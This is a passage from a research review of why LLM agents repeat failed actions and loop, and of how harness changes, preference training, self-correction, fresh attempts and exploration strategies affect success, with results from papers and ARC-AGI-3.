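The remedies that reduced repetition most did not help the agent solve more tasks. The instruction not to repeat calls had the best success rate, but its effect on repetition could be chance, and it did not lower the probability of a repeat on the larger set of prepared failures. Gumaan has no firm explanation for the extra successes. With only 24 tasks, a difference of two solved tasks means little, and even the drop from 31% to 16% with the description could be chance.

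The ban blocks the last token of a forbidden string, so the model can still write a call that begins the same way, whether corrected or worse. In one run, the model had failed five times to save a converted distance to a file, using the same faulty argument each time. Under the ban, it kept that argument and added pieces of the error message as another, which changed the call but brought the model no closer to saving the file.

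Blocking duplicate calls gave a similar result in a larger model. Chen and colleagues had the harness refuse any call that Qwen3-8B had already made and return the earlier result with a warning. Few repeated calls ran, but the agent still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and its success rate stayed at about 25%. A reminder that appeared when the agent seemed stuck did no better.

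For larger open models, the position of information about a failure in the conversation also matters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The tests used temporary errors, after which the agent should retry, and errors such as a refused permission, after which it should stop and tell the user. In some conditions, the harness added a note describing the failure and stating the right response.

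Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly after 95% of the permanent errors when it saw the ordinary record. It stopped only 2% of the time when the harness deleted the failed call and put a note in the user's earlier message, but every time when the harness kept the call and put the same note in a new message after it. Llama-3.1-8B had the same problem, and even an added instruction not to call any tool again failed in all 60 cases. The other models were much less sensitive to whether the failed call stayed, so keeping it and adding a note afterwards looks like the safer default.

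Woo and colleagues then built this method into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, it raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. The software recognized errors by their wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of them. A version that knew the exact type of each failure raised success by another 17 to 19 points. On a second benchmark with longer tasks, neither version helped.

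Advice to retry also has a risk that these tests did not measure. If a payment went through but the confirmation timed out, a second attempt could charge the customer twice.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues report in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* (undated) that an agent's choice of actions becomes steadily more predictable for tens or even hundreds of turns before the agent starts to loop. They tried two ways of responding to early signs of a loop, raising the randomness of the output and summarizing the history. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the share of runs with loops fell from 13.7% to 8.2% with more randomness and to 9.6% with summaries. The reductions were smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model.

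Timing may partly explain why summaries reduce loops here when compression caused them in CodeGym. A summary made in response to a developing loop can remove repetitive text that is no longer useful, whereas routine compression can remove the record of what the agent has just done. Differences in the models and tasks may also contribute.

### Training on the agent's own loops

Blocking a repeated call leaves the model's preference for it unchanged. Chen and colleagues tried to change the preference itself, using the agent's own runs as training data:

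1. They let the compressed agent work on training tasks and marked each repeated call that brought the same result.
2. They looked later in the same run for the first different action that was not itself a repeat. In the server puzzle, this was the call that marked the server as visited.
3. They paired the two actions with the history just before the repeat and trained the model to prefer the later action.

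The method needs no correct answers and no human or model to judge the actions. Failed runs can also supply useful pairs, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from them.

The training uses direct preference optimization, which compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy of the original, π₀. If *y*⁺ is the better action, *y*⁻ the repeated one and *x* the history before it, the loss is:

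*L* = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training responds to a given difference. The loss falls when the better action gains probability relative to the repeated one, even if both become less likely. Training made the better action slightly less likely and the repeated action far less likely, so the model mainly learned what to avoid.

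Both the repeated action and the better action in each training pair mattered. Qwen3-8B looped in 37.7% of runs when trained only to imitate the better actions, and in 41.9% when each better action was replaced with a random action from the same history. With the full method, it looped in 6.1% of runs.

The effect on success depended on the model. All the "before" and "after" figures below are with compression:

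| Model | Runs with loops, before and after | Success, before and after | Success with full history, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5% |

For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, training recovered most of the success lost to compression. Qwen3-8B stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks. Its average run shrank from 15.0 steps to 4.67, partly because it gave a final answer sooner. On the 164 tasks where the trained version answered within four steps on average, it succeeded 30.1% of the time and took an average of 2.7 steps. The original model had the same success rate on those tasks but took an average of 13.0 steps. Many of the repeated steps therefore wasted computing time, but removing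 them did not enable the smaller model to solve the puzzles.

Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, but that doesn't explain the whole reduction. Within steps 5 to 9, the share of actions that were unhelpful repeats still fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

Another experiment shows even more clearly that looping less and succeeding more don't always go together. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments, it still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs, almost as often as before, yet its success rate rose to 31.3%. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, a version trained on pairs from several environments looped much less than the original, but its success rate was 5.8%, down from 7.0%.

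Developers can also train agents to make fewer invalid calls, which leaves fewer failures to recover from. In *The Cost of Failure*, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 41.2% of ALFWorld tasks when trained with rewards for both completing tasks and making valid calls, compared with 31.2% when rewarded only for completing them. However, an agent can still repeat valid calls that don't help.

### What is known about larger models

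The direct evidence for copying comes from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in larger models. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that estimate anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects the estimate as a prediction.

Tests of larger open models don't suggest a general tendency to repeat failed calls. In the first tests by Woo and colleagues, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried after at most 37% of temporary errors, even though retrying was correct. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, retried after 98%. A model could still have some tendency to copy that other influences outweigh, but these tests did not measure it separately.

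Chen and colleagues found more evidence that losing history affects commercial models. They ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on CodeGym with its full history and with the history compressed into summaries. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger compression, it looped in 33.1% of runs with full history and 61.9% with summaries. Two smaller Gemini models also looped more with summaries. But the harness began summarizing at only 1,400 tokens, far below the limits of real products, and the researchers ran each setting only once. The experiment shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro can lose track of its actions when its context is very small, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in normal use.

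*The Cost of Failure* reports only a correlation between invalid actions and failure for GPT-5.1. The model succeeded in 80.5% of ALFWorld runs without an invalid action and 33.3% of those with one. As with loops, harder tasks could explain the gap. All of these commercial models are older than the strongest agents of late 2026. Measuring corrective gain takes only a few hundred short computations per model, so a developer with access to a frontier model's probabilities could easily test that model for copying.

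## When self-correction helps and when it does not

An agent that stops repeating a failed action still has to find something better to do. Suppose the first patch in the pagination repair didn't work. The agent could reread the patch and look for a mistake without any new information, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. It could run the tests and use the error message to revise the patch, which is correction from outside evidence. Or it could discard the patch and start again from the bug report alone. These three methods work under different conditions.

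### The claim of 2023

Early papers reported large gains from asking models to review their own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced several of those gains to the use of an answer key. The experimenters' software compared each answer with the key and stopped as soon as the model was right, so a revision could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Under that rule, even random guessing would eventually score 100% on a multiple-choice test.

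Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without the answer key. Without it, the model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback and answered again, for up to two rounds.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
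| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't tell whether their own reasoning was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions probably collapsed partly because the wrong options in that test sound plausible, and a request to review the answer may have led the model to pick another one.

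Independent attempts improved accuracy more than debate did for the same number of responses. On the math problems, GPT-3.5 got 76.7% right with one answer and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine independent answers. When copies of the model debated each other, also producing nine responses, they got 83.0% right.

### The arithmetic of a revision

Let *p* be the share of answers that are right before a revision, *b* the rate at which the revision breaks right answers, and *f* the rate at which it fixes wrong ones. The new accuracy is:

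*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If *p* = 0.70, *b* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.15, revising 100 answers breaks 7 of the 70 right ones and fixes 4.5 of the 30 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 0.675. Accuracy falls even though the model fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it breaks right ones, because it starts with more right answers than wrong ones.

If the rates stay constant, accuracy falls to 0.656, then 0.642, and approaches *f*/(*f* + *b*), here 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. At that level, each revision breaks six answers in every hundred and fixes six. A model that started at 0.40 would rise towards the same limit. A revision therefore raises accuracy only if the model is below 0.60.

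*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula and tests it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo. The two rates, measured in a single round, closely predicted accuracy over five rounds. But the models saw only the latest answer each time, which makes constant rates more plausible. An agent usually sees all its earlier attempts, and the errors that survive several rounds are probably the hardest to fix.

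A perfect check makes *b* zero, because the model never revises a right answer. Every round then removes a share *f* of the remaining errors, and accuracy approaches 100%. The answer key was such a check in the early experiments. A software test is an imperfect one, because it keeps the model from revising any code that passes, including faulty code, as with Ark's patch for invalid orders.

### What newer models do

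In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted how many correct answers revision broke and how many wrong answers it fixed in 29 open models, some trained to reason at length. Unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Four examples, including one where accuracy fell, show how the rates of breaking and fixing answers affect accuracy. The break-even points follow from Zhang's counts.

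| Model and task | First accuracy | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even point | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school math | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school math | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal inference | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 92% | 77.8% |

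Both Llama models fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The larger one changed far fewer right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell while the smaller one's did not, because it started above the accuracy at which fixes and new errors cancel out. The two DeepSeek reasoning models improved because they rarely changed right answers to wrong ones. Reasoning training doesn't guarantee improvement, however. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5% on school math, then fixed 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong, although about half of its first attempts had hit a length limit before the reasoning was complete.

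So the 2023 claim no longer holds in general, and the task matters at least as much as the model. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial and open models and found the largest gains where answers are easy to check. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which is hard to do but easy to check by substituting the values. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on this task from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a difficult reasoning benchmark, the same model fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 97% to 100% on the formulas and from 84.0% to 85.1% on BBEH, but it had little room to improve.

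In materials science, by contrast, checking a calculation takes nearly as much knowledge as doing it. When five models without extended reasoning tried to correct their own answers in *MatSciBench* (2025), they made 342 worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a model changed a right answer to a wrong one, it was trying to fix an error that didn't exist.

Reasoning models also reconsider their work before they answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined this in eight open reasoning models on math problems. They found each point where a model's written reasoning reached a possible answer, then checked whether further reasoning changed it. More than 90% of these reflections only confirmed the answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reasoning after the first possible answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised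 accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

That count leaves out any mistake a model catches before it reaches its first answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the written reasoning of open models, and the models often corrected them within the same response. But inserted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own. According to *ReflectPO* (2026), agents tested on ReflecTool-Bench were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognizing external ones.

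Stronger models might even find their remaining errors harder to fix, since they no longer make the easy ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) calls this the error depth hypothesis. It is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The strongest of the paper's three models, from DeepSeek, corrected 17% of its errors unaided, while the other two corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times that share. But the DeepSeek model made only 30 errors, so its figure rests on about five corrections. By contrast, in Zhang's results for school math, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fixed a larger share of its errors than the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

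### Repairing an attempt or starting again

If a test is available, the agent at least knows when it has failed. It can then repair the failed attempt or start again. Many evaluations compare repair with a single attempt rather than with starting again, so gains attributed to the error message might have come from any extra attempt.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated these effects in Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model wrote short Python programs for 378 tasks and had up to eight more attempts after a failure. For a fresh attempt, the model saw only the original task. In the other conditions, it also saw its failed program and one of three kinds of feedback: only a notice that the program was wrong, the test output, or the test output with an instruction to diagnose the fault first.

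| What the model saw | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a diagnosis first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, repair with the test output added 12.2 points, while fresh attempts added 18.3. The test output made no detectable difference compared with the bare notice. Verma attributes the smaller gain from repair to anchoring, where a model that sees its failed program makes small edits instead of reconsidering the approach. Between 33% and 68% of repairs were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. This resembles the copying of failed tool calls in very small models. Context length doesn't explain the difference,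 because adding solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect.

Anchoring did less harm when the first attempt was better. Across six configurations, including two DeepSeek-Coder models, the loss from seeing the failed program ranged from 13.8 points for the weakest model to 1.9 points for the strongest, where it was not statistically significant.

In somewhat larger models, repair catches up. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave four models five attempts at each of 164 programming problems:

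| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair also used fewer tokens, less than half as many for Qwen3 32B. The differences amount to a handful of problems, and the fresh attempts used more random sampling than the repairs did, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, both experiments suggest that a weak model does better starting over, while a more capable one loses little by looking at its failed program and may gain from the error message.

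The content of the message also matters. A name error message identifies the undefined variable or function. Across the seven models in the wider test, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, repair fixed about 77% of name errors on these problems, but only about 45% of failures where the program ran and gave the wrong result.

An agent can't always make a fresh attempt. Rewriting a function from scratch only uses more tokens, but an agent that has changed a database or sent an email can't start again from the same state unless the harness can undo those actions. Fresh attempts also require a test or a vote to decide which answer to keep.

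### Errors that breed more errors

Leaving failed attempts in the history also risks self-conditioning. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested for this with a very easy task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each word in a set of five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even if that total was already wrong, so each mistake counted only once.

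The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. Accuracy was much higher with an error-free history of the same length, so length alone couldn't explain the effect.

The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. But Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where they reason in writing before each answer, stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for correct results may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever is in its context. Earlier reasoning was also absent from the history, and the models didn't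 refer back to their old answers. In longer agent work, earlier mistakes also remain in files and settings, and this result doesn't establish that reasoning models are unaffected by those.

Gemma3-12B also kept going longer when it saw only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. But its task was to keep a running total, which requires only the last total and the next number. An agent that forgets older steps may lose its record of what it has tried, and losing that record caused loops in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

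Telling the models to recheck their total on every turn was less successful. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. These estimates rest on judgments about why a run failed, so they are much weaker evidence than the controlled task.

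A reliable outside value can stop a model from carrying an earlier error forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records with thinking turned off, then secretly added ten to one of the model's earlier numbers. Without reminders, the model continued from the wrong count in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the right count within one or two steps in all 20 runs.

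### Loops inside written reasoning

A reasoning model can also get stuck before it acts, writing the same text over and over. A harness's check for repeated tool calls won't detect this, because there are no calls to compare.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied looping in open models on AIME, a high-school math contest. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive pieces of text) at least 20 times. This definition is far stricter than those used for agents' actions, and an ordinary double check would fall far short of it.

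At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely next token, every reasoning model looped on some problems. Larger models looped less:

| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3-1.5B | 4% |

The last two rows suggest a cause. Developers made OpenThinker3-1.5B by distillation, training it on the written reasoning of a larger model. If it had learned the larger model's behavior perfectly, it would loop no more than that model does. Pipis and colleagues therefore blame errors in learning and propose two ways such errors lead to loops.

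A model can loop when the right step is hard to learn. Suppose the training examples reach a junction with five exits, take the right exit 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which exit is right spreads the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Going back is now the most likely choice, so at temperature 0 the model goes back every time it reaches the junction. A small model trained on puzzles of this kind did loop in this way. In mathematics, restating a known fact corresponds to going back. On one problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating how to sort a pair of letters, but QwQ-32B made progress when it took over from the same point.

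The other is a slight preference that persists. A model that slightly favours one of several equally good options tends to favour it again whenever it returns to that choice. On a problem about divisibility, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, then repeated the mistake several times. It had detected that something was wrong, which many models in the self-correction experiments did not, but it had no way to do anything different.

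Repetition then makes further repetition more likely, because a model assigns a higher probability to a text the more often it has repeated it. Harder problems also make loops more likely. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones.

Raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely continuations more often, removed most of the looping, but the students' responses were still much longer than the teacher's. In one version of the junction puzzle, a model at temperature 1 needed an average of 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap for that reason. Changing the training examples worked better in a related puzzle, where a model trained to favor unvisited exits stopped looping entirely at temperature 0. Nobody has shown that this carries over to full-sized reasoning models,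 and the puzzles are far simpler than real reasoning.

### When another revision is worth making

To decide when to allow unaided revision, a developer can run the model on a few hundred tasks with known answers and measure the share of wrong answers it fixes (*f*) and the share of right answers it breaks (*b*). The developer should allow revision only where first-attempt accuracy is below the break-even point, *f*/(*f* + *b*). If breaking a right answer does more harm than missing a correction, the cutoff should be lower. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fixed 130 math answers and broke 44, so revising was worthwhile unless breaking a right answer does about three times as much harm as fixing a wrong one does good. These rates apply only to the tasks and instructions tested. When Zhang tried five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider reading questions, all five lowered average accuracy, and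 the more forceful requests to change the answer lowered it most.

Another approach is to revise only the answers that look doubtful, using signals such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those picked by a trained filter raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal questions, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the filter left it at 56.1%. These filter results are exploratory, but they suggest that any filter should be compared with both always revising and never revising.

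When a test or another outside check exists, one or two rounds of repair are usually worth trying. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the gain from all four. Later rounds sometimes succeed, but when they will can't be predicted from the errors alone. On one problem, Llama 4 Scout went from a type error to a wrong result, back to a type error and then to a correct program. On another, Llama 4 Maverick went from a wrong result to a name error, then to two more wrong results and a timeout.

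A fresh attempt is better than another repair when the model is weak at the task, its repairs are nearly identical, or the history is full of its own mistakes. This requires a harness that can restore the starting state and some way to check the result. If fresh attempts also keep failing, the task may be beyond the model's ability, and more repairs or fresh attempts will mostly use up the budget.

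## Whether novelty makes agents loop

A common explanation for looping is that an agent facing a problem unlike anything in its training has no plan to follow, so it keeps trying the few things it can think of. This is plausible but hard to test, because novel problems also tend to be difficult in other ways that could cause looping.

### What makes a problem novel

A problem is novel to an agent if neither the model's training nor its context supplies a plan that would work with only small changes. Novelty therefore depends on the agent as well as the problem. A puzzle written last week may be familiar if it works like an old one, and an obscure database error may be novel to one model but not another. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to guess whether a problem is novel to a particular model.

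Other features of a problem can also leave an agent stuck, and each can occur without novelty:

| Source of trouble | Example on a familiar problem |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | multiplying two 30-digit numbers without a calculator |
| Length | renaming a function in 400 files |
| Missing information | logging in to a database when only the user has the password |
| No way to check progress | making a speech more moving |

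*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a practical test of novelty for a set of video games built to evaluate AI. Two games are probably too alike if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the combined length of two programs that each solve one. The test compares the games only with each other, so it can't show how much they differ from a model's training data, though the designers also tried to avoid resemblances to existing games.

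### The argument from novelty to loops

Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. On a novel problem, no learned plan applies, so the agent must explore.
2. Exploring well requires varied attempts, and revised beliefs when the results contradict the old ones.
3. Agents are poor at both.
4. Agents therefore loop on novel problems.

Poor exploration on novel problems doesn't by itself show that novelty makes agents loop, because an agent can explore badly without repeating itself, for instance by trying one unrelated idea after another. Agents also loop on familiar work, as GLM-5.2 did when it ran the same successful database query 254 times. In the joint testing exercise, agents repeated themselves more often on hard tasks, but those tasks weren't necessarily more novel.

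Some direct evidence suggests that models explore less than people do. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) used a game in which the player picks one of six potions and then guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. They compared 175 people with 50 runs each of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People explored the potions gradually and differed in how they did so. Most models either performed poorly or kept brewing a potion whose recipe they had already found, and runs of the same model varied little.

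The same pattern held when the researchers replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words, so the vocabulary was probably not responsible. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, but asking models to reason step by step helped only a little. However, players choose their own goals in this game, and repeating a success isn't a mistake in the way repeating a failed action is.

### A puzzle with hidden rules

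The Lockbox, the mechanical puzzle that Zenkri and Brock used, comes closer to the situation in the argument. It has four moving parts, each with two positions. Whether a part can move depends on the positions of the others, and the agent has to work out these rules by trying moves. The agent succeeds if it moves the target part within 20 steps.

OpenAI's o1 first chose the moves for a real robot arm. It received the puzzle as color images, images with depth, or an exact text description, with ten trials of each. It succeeded in 80% of trials with each type of input, but took 11 steps to reach that rate with color images and 15 with the exact description. A hand-written strategy modeled on how people solve such puzzles reached 80% in 9 steps and eventually succeeded in every trial.

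With only ten trials of each kind, the difference between 11 and 15 steps could easily be chance. But o1 also misjudged the result of about 22% of its moves with color images, compared with 5% with the exact description, and Zenkri and Brock suspected that these mistakes were helping.

In a simulation with GPT-4o, the software sometimes reported the opposite of what a move had done. Researchers tried seven rates of false reports, from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials at each. GPT-4o succeeded in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) when every report was true. Its success rate peaked when 40% of the reports were false, at roughly 20 of 30 trials, or about 2.85 times as many. About 80% of trials contained a loop when every report was true, and that figure was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were false.

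Zenkri and Brock argue that a failed move leaves the puzzle unchanged, so the agent sees the same state again and nothing prompts it to choose differently. A false report makes the state look new. This explanation is probably incomplete. On the most generous reading of the figures, 46% of trials at the peak were free of loops, yet about 66% succeeded, so at least a fifth succeeded despite containing a loop.

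The Lockbox results show that accurate feedback isn't enough to get an agent out of a loop. They don't show that novelty caused the loops, because the study didn't include a puzzle with familiar rules for comparison. Both models tested are also well behind current ones, as Zenkri and Brock acknowledge.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, consists of 135 games played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player has a few possible actions and receives no instructions, not even about how to win. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed, so the often-quoted statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

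The score depends on efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a* actions, the agent's score for completing that level is:

(*h*/*a*)²

An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, later levels count for more, and the official test cuts the agent off after five times the human median number of actions for a level. An agent could score near zero by looping, by wandering aimlessly, or by exploring carefully until it ran out of actions.

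When the benchmark launched in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 0.5%. The table shows how quickly that changed. All scores are for games the developers had not seen. The figures for the last three models come from ARC Prize's December 4 results, as reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
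| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

#### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning in 160 recorded runs with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target pattern.

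The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. This is a problem for the first step of the argument, because the models did have learned plans and applied them, but the plans were wrong for the game. An agent can therefore start to go wrong on a novel problem because it fails to recognize that the problem is novel.

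The third failure was winning a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. This resembles the fixation described earlier, where an agent varies its actions but keeps the same mistaken idea.

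GPT-5.5 had almost the opposite problem. Its reasoning often included the right idea among several others, but it didn't commit to that idea. In a game about mirror images, its reasoning identified the mirroring, then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. More variety would hardly have helped there. This reasoning came from a special mode that prompted GPT-5.5 to explain more, so its behavior in the scored runs may have differed somewhat. ARC Prize's analysis also doesn't report how often either model repeated actions, so it can't show how much of their failure was looping.

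#### What the setup changed

OpenAI traced GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to a different cause. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

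OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced roughly one-sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games.

OpenAI stands to benefit from this explanation, but ARC Prize later found a similar gap on the hidden games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the provider's setup also preserves private reasoning and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with that setup even at the lowest reasoning setting, while its best score on the standard setup was 62.7%. ARC Prize still reports results from both setups because the standard one gives every model the same simple interface and lets the model decide which notes to keep.

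The games were equally novel under both setups, so novelty alone can't explain the low scores on the standard one. Lost history caused much of the trouble, as it did when Chen and colleagues compressed Qwen3-8B's history. Novelty may still have made the loss more harmful. In a familiar game, an agent that loses its history can rely on what it learned in training, but in a new one everything it knows about the rules comes from its own recent actions.

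The GPT-6 Astra results also undermine the claim that agents explore poorly. With the provider's setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

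These games have fixed rules and a definite end, which many real tasks lack. They may also be less novel to recent models than to the first ones tested, because a developer could train a model on many similar games, a risk that *ARC-AGI-3* discusses. The Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their color code in its reasoning although it wasn't in the prompt.

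### Varied attempts as a remedy

Recording what an agent has tried and directing it to something new is a better way to make it vary its actions than using false reports. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, built a program that keeps a graph of the game states it has visited and uses the graph to explore systematically. Without any training, the program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in a preview of ARC-AGI-3, far more than the language-model agents of the time. A program can therefore avoid going in circles in a novel game without understanding the game.

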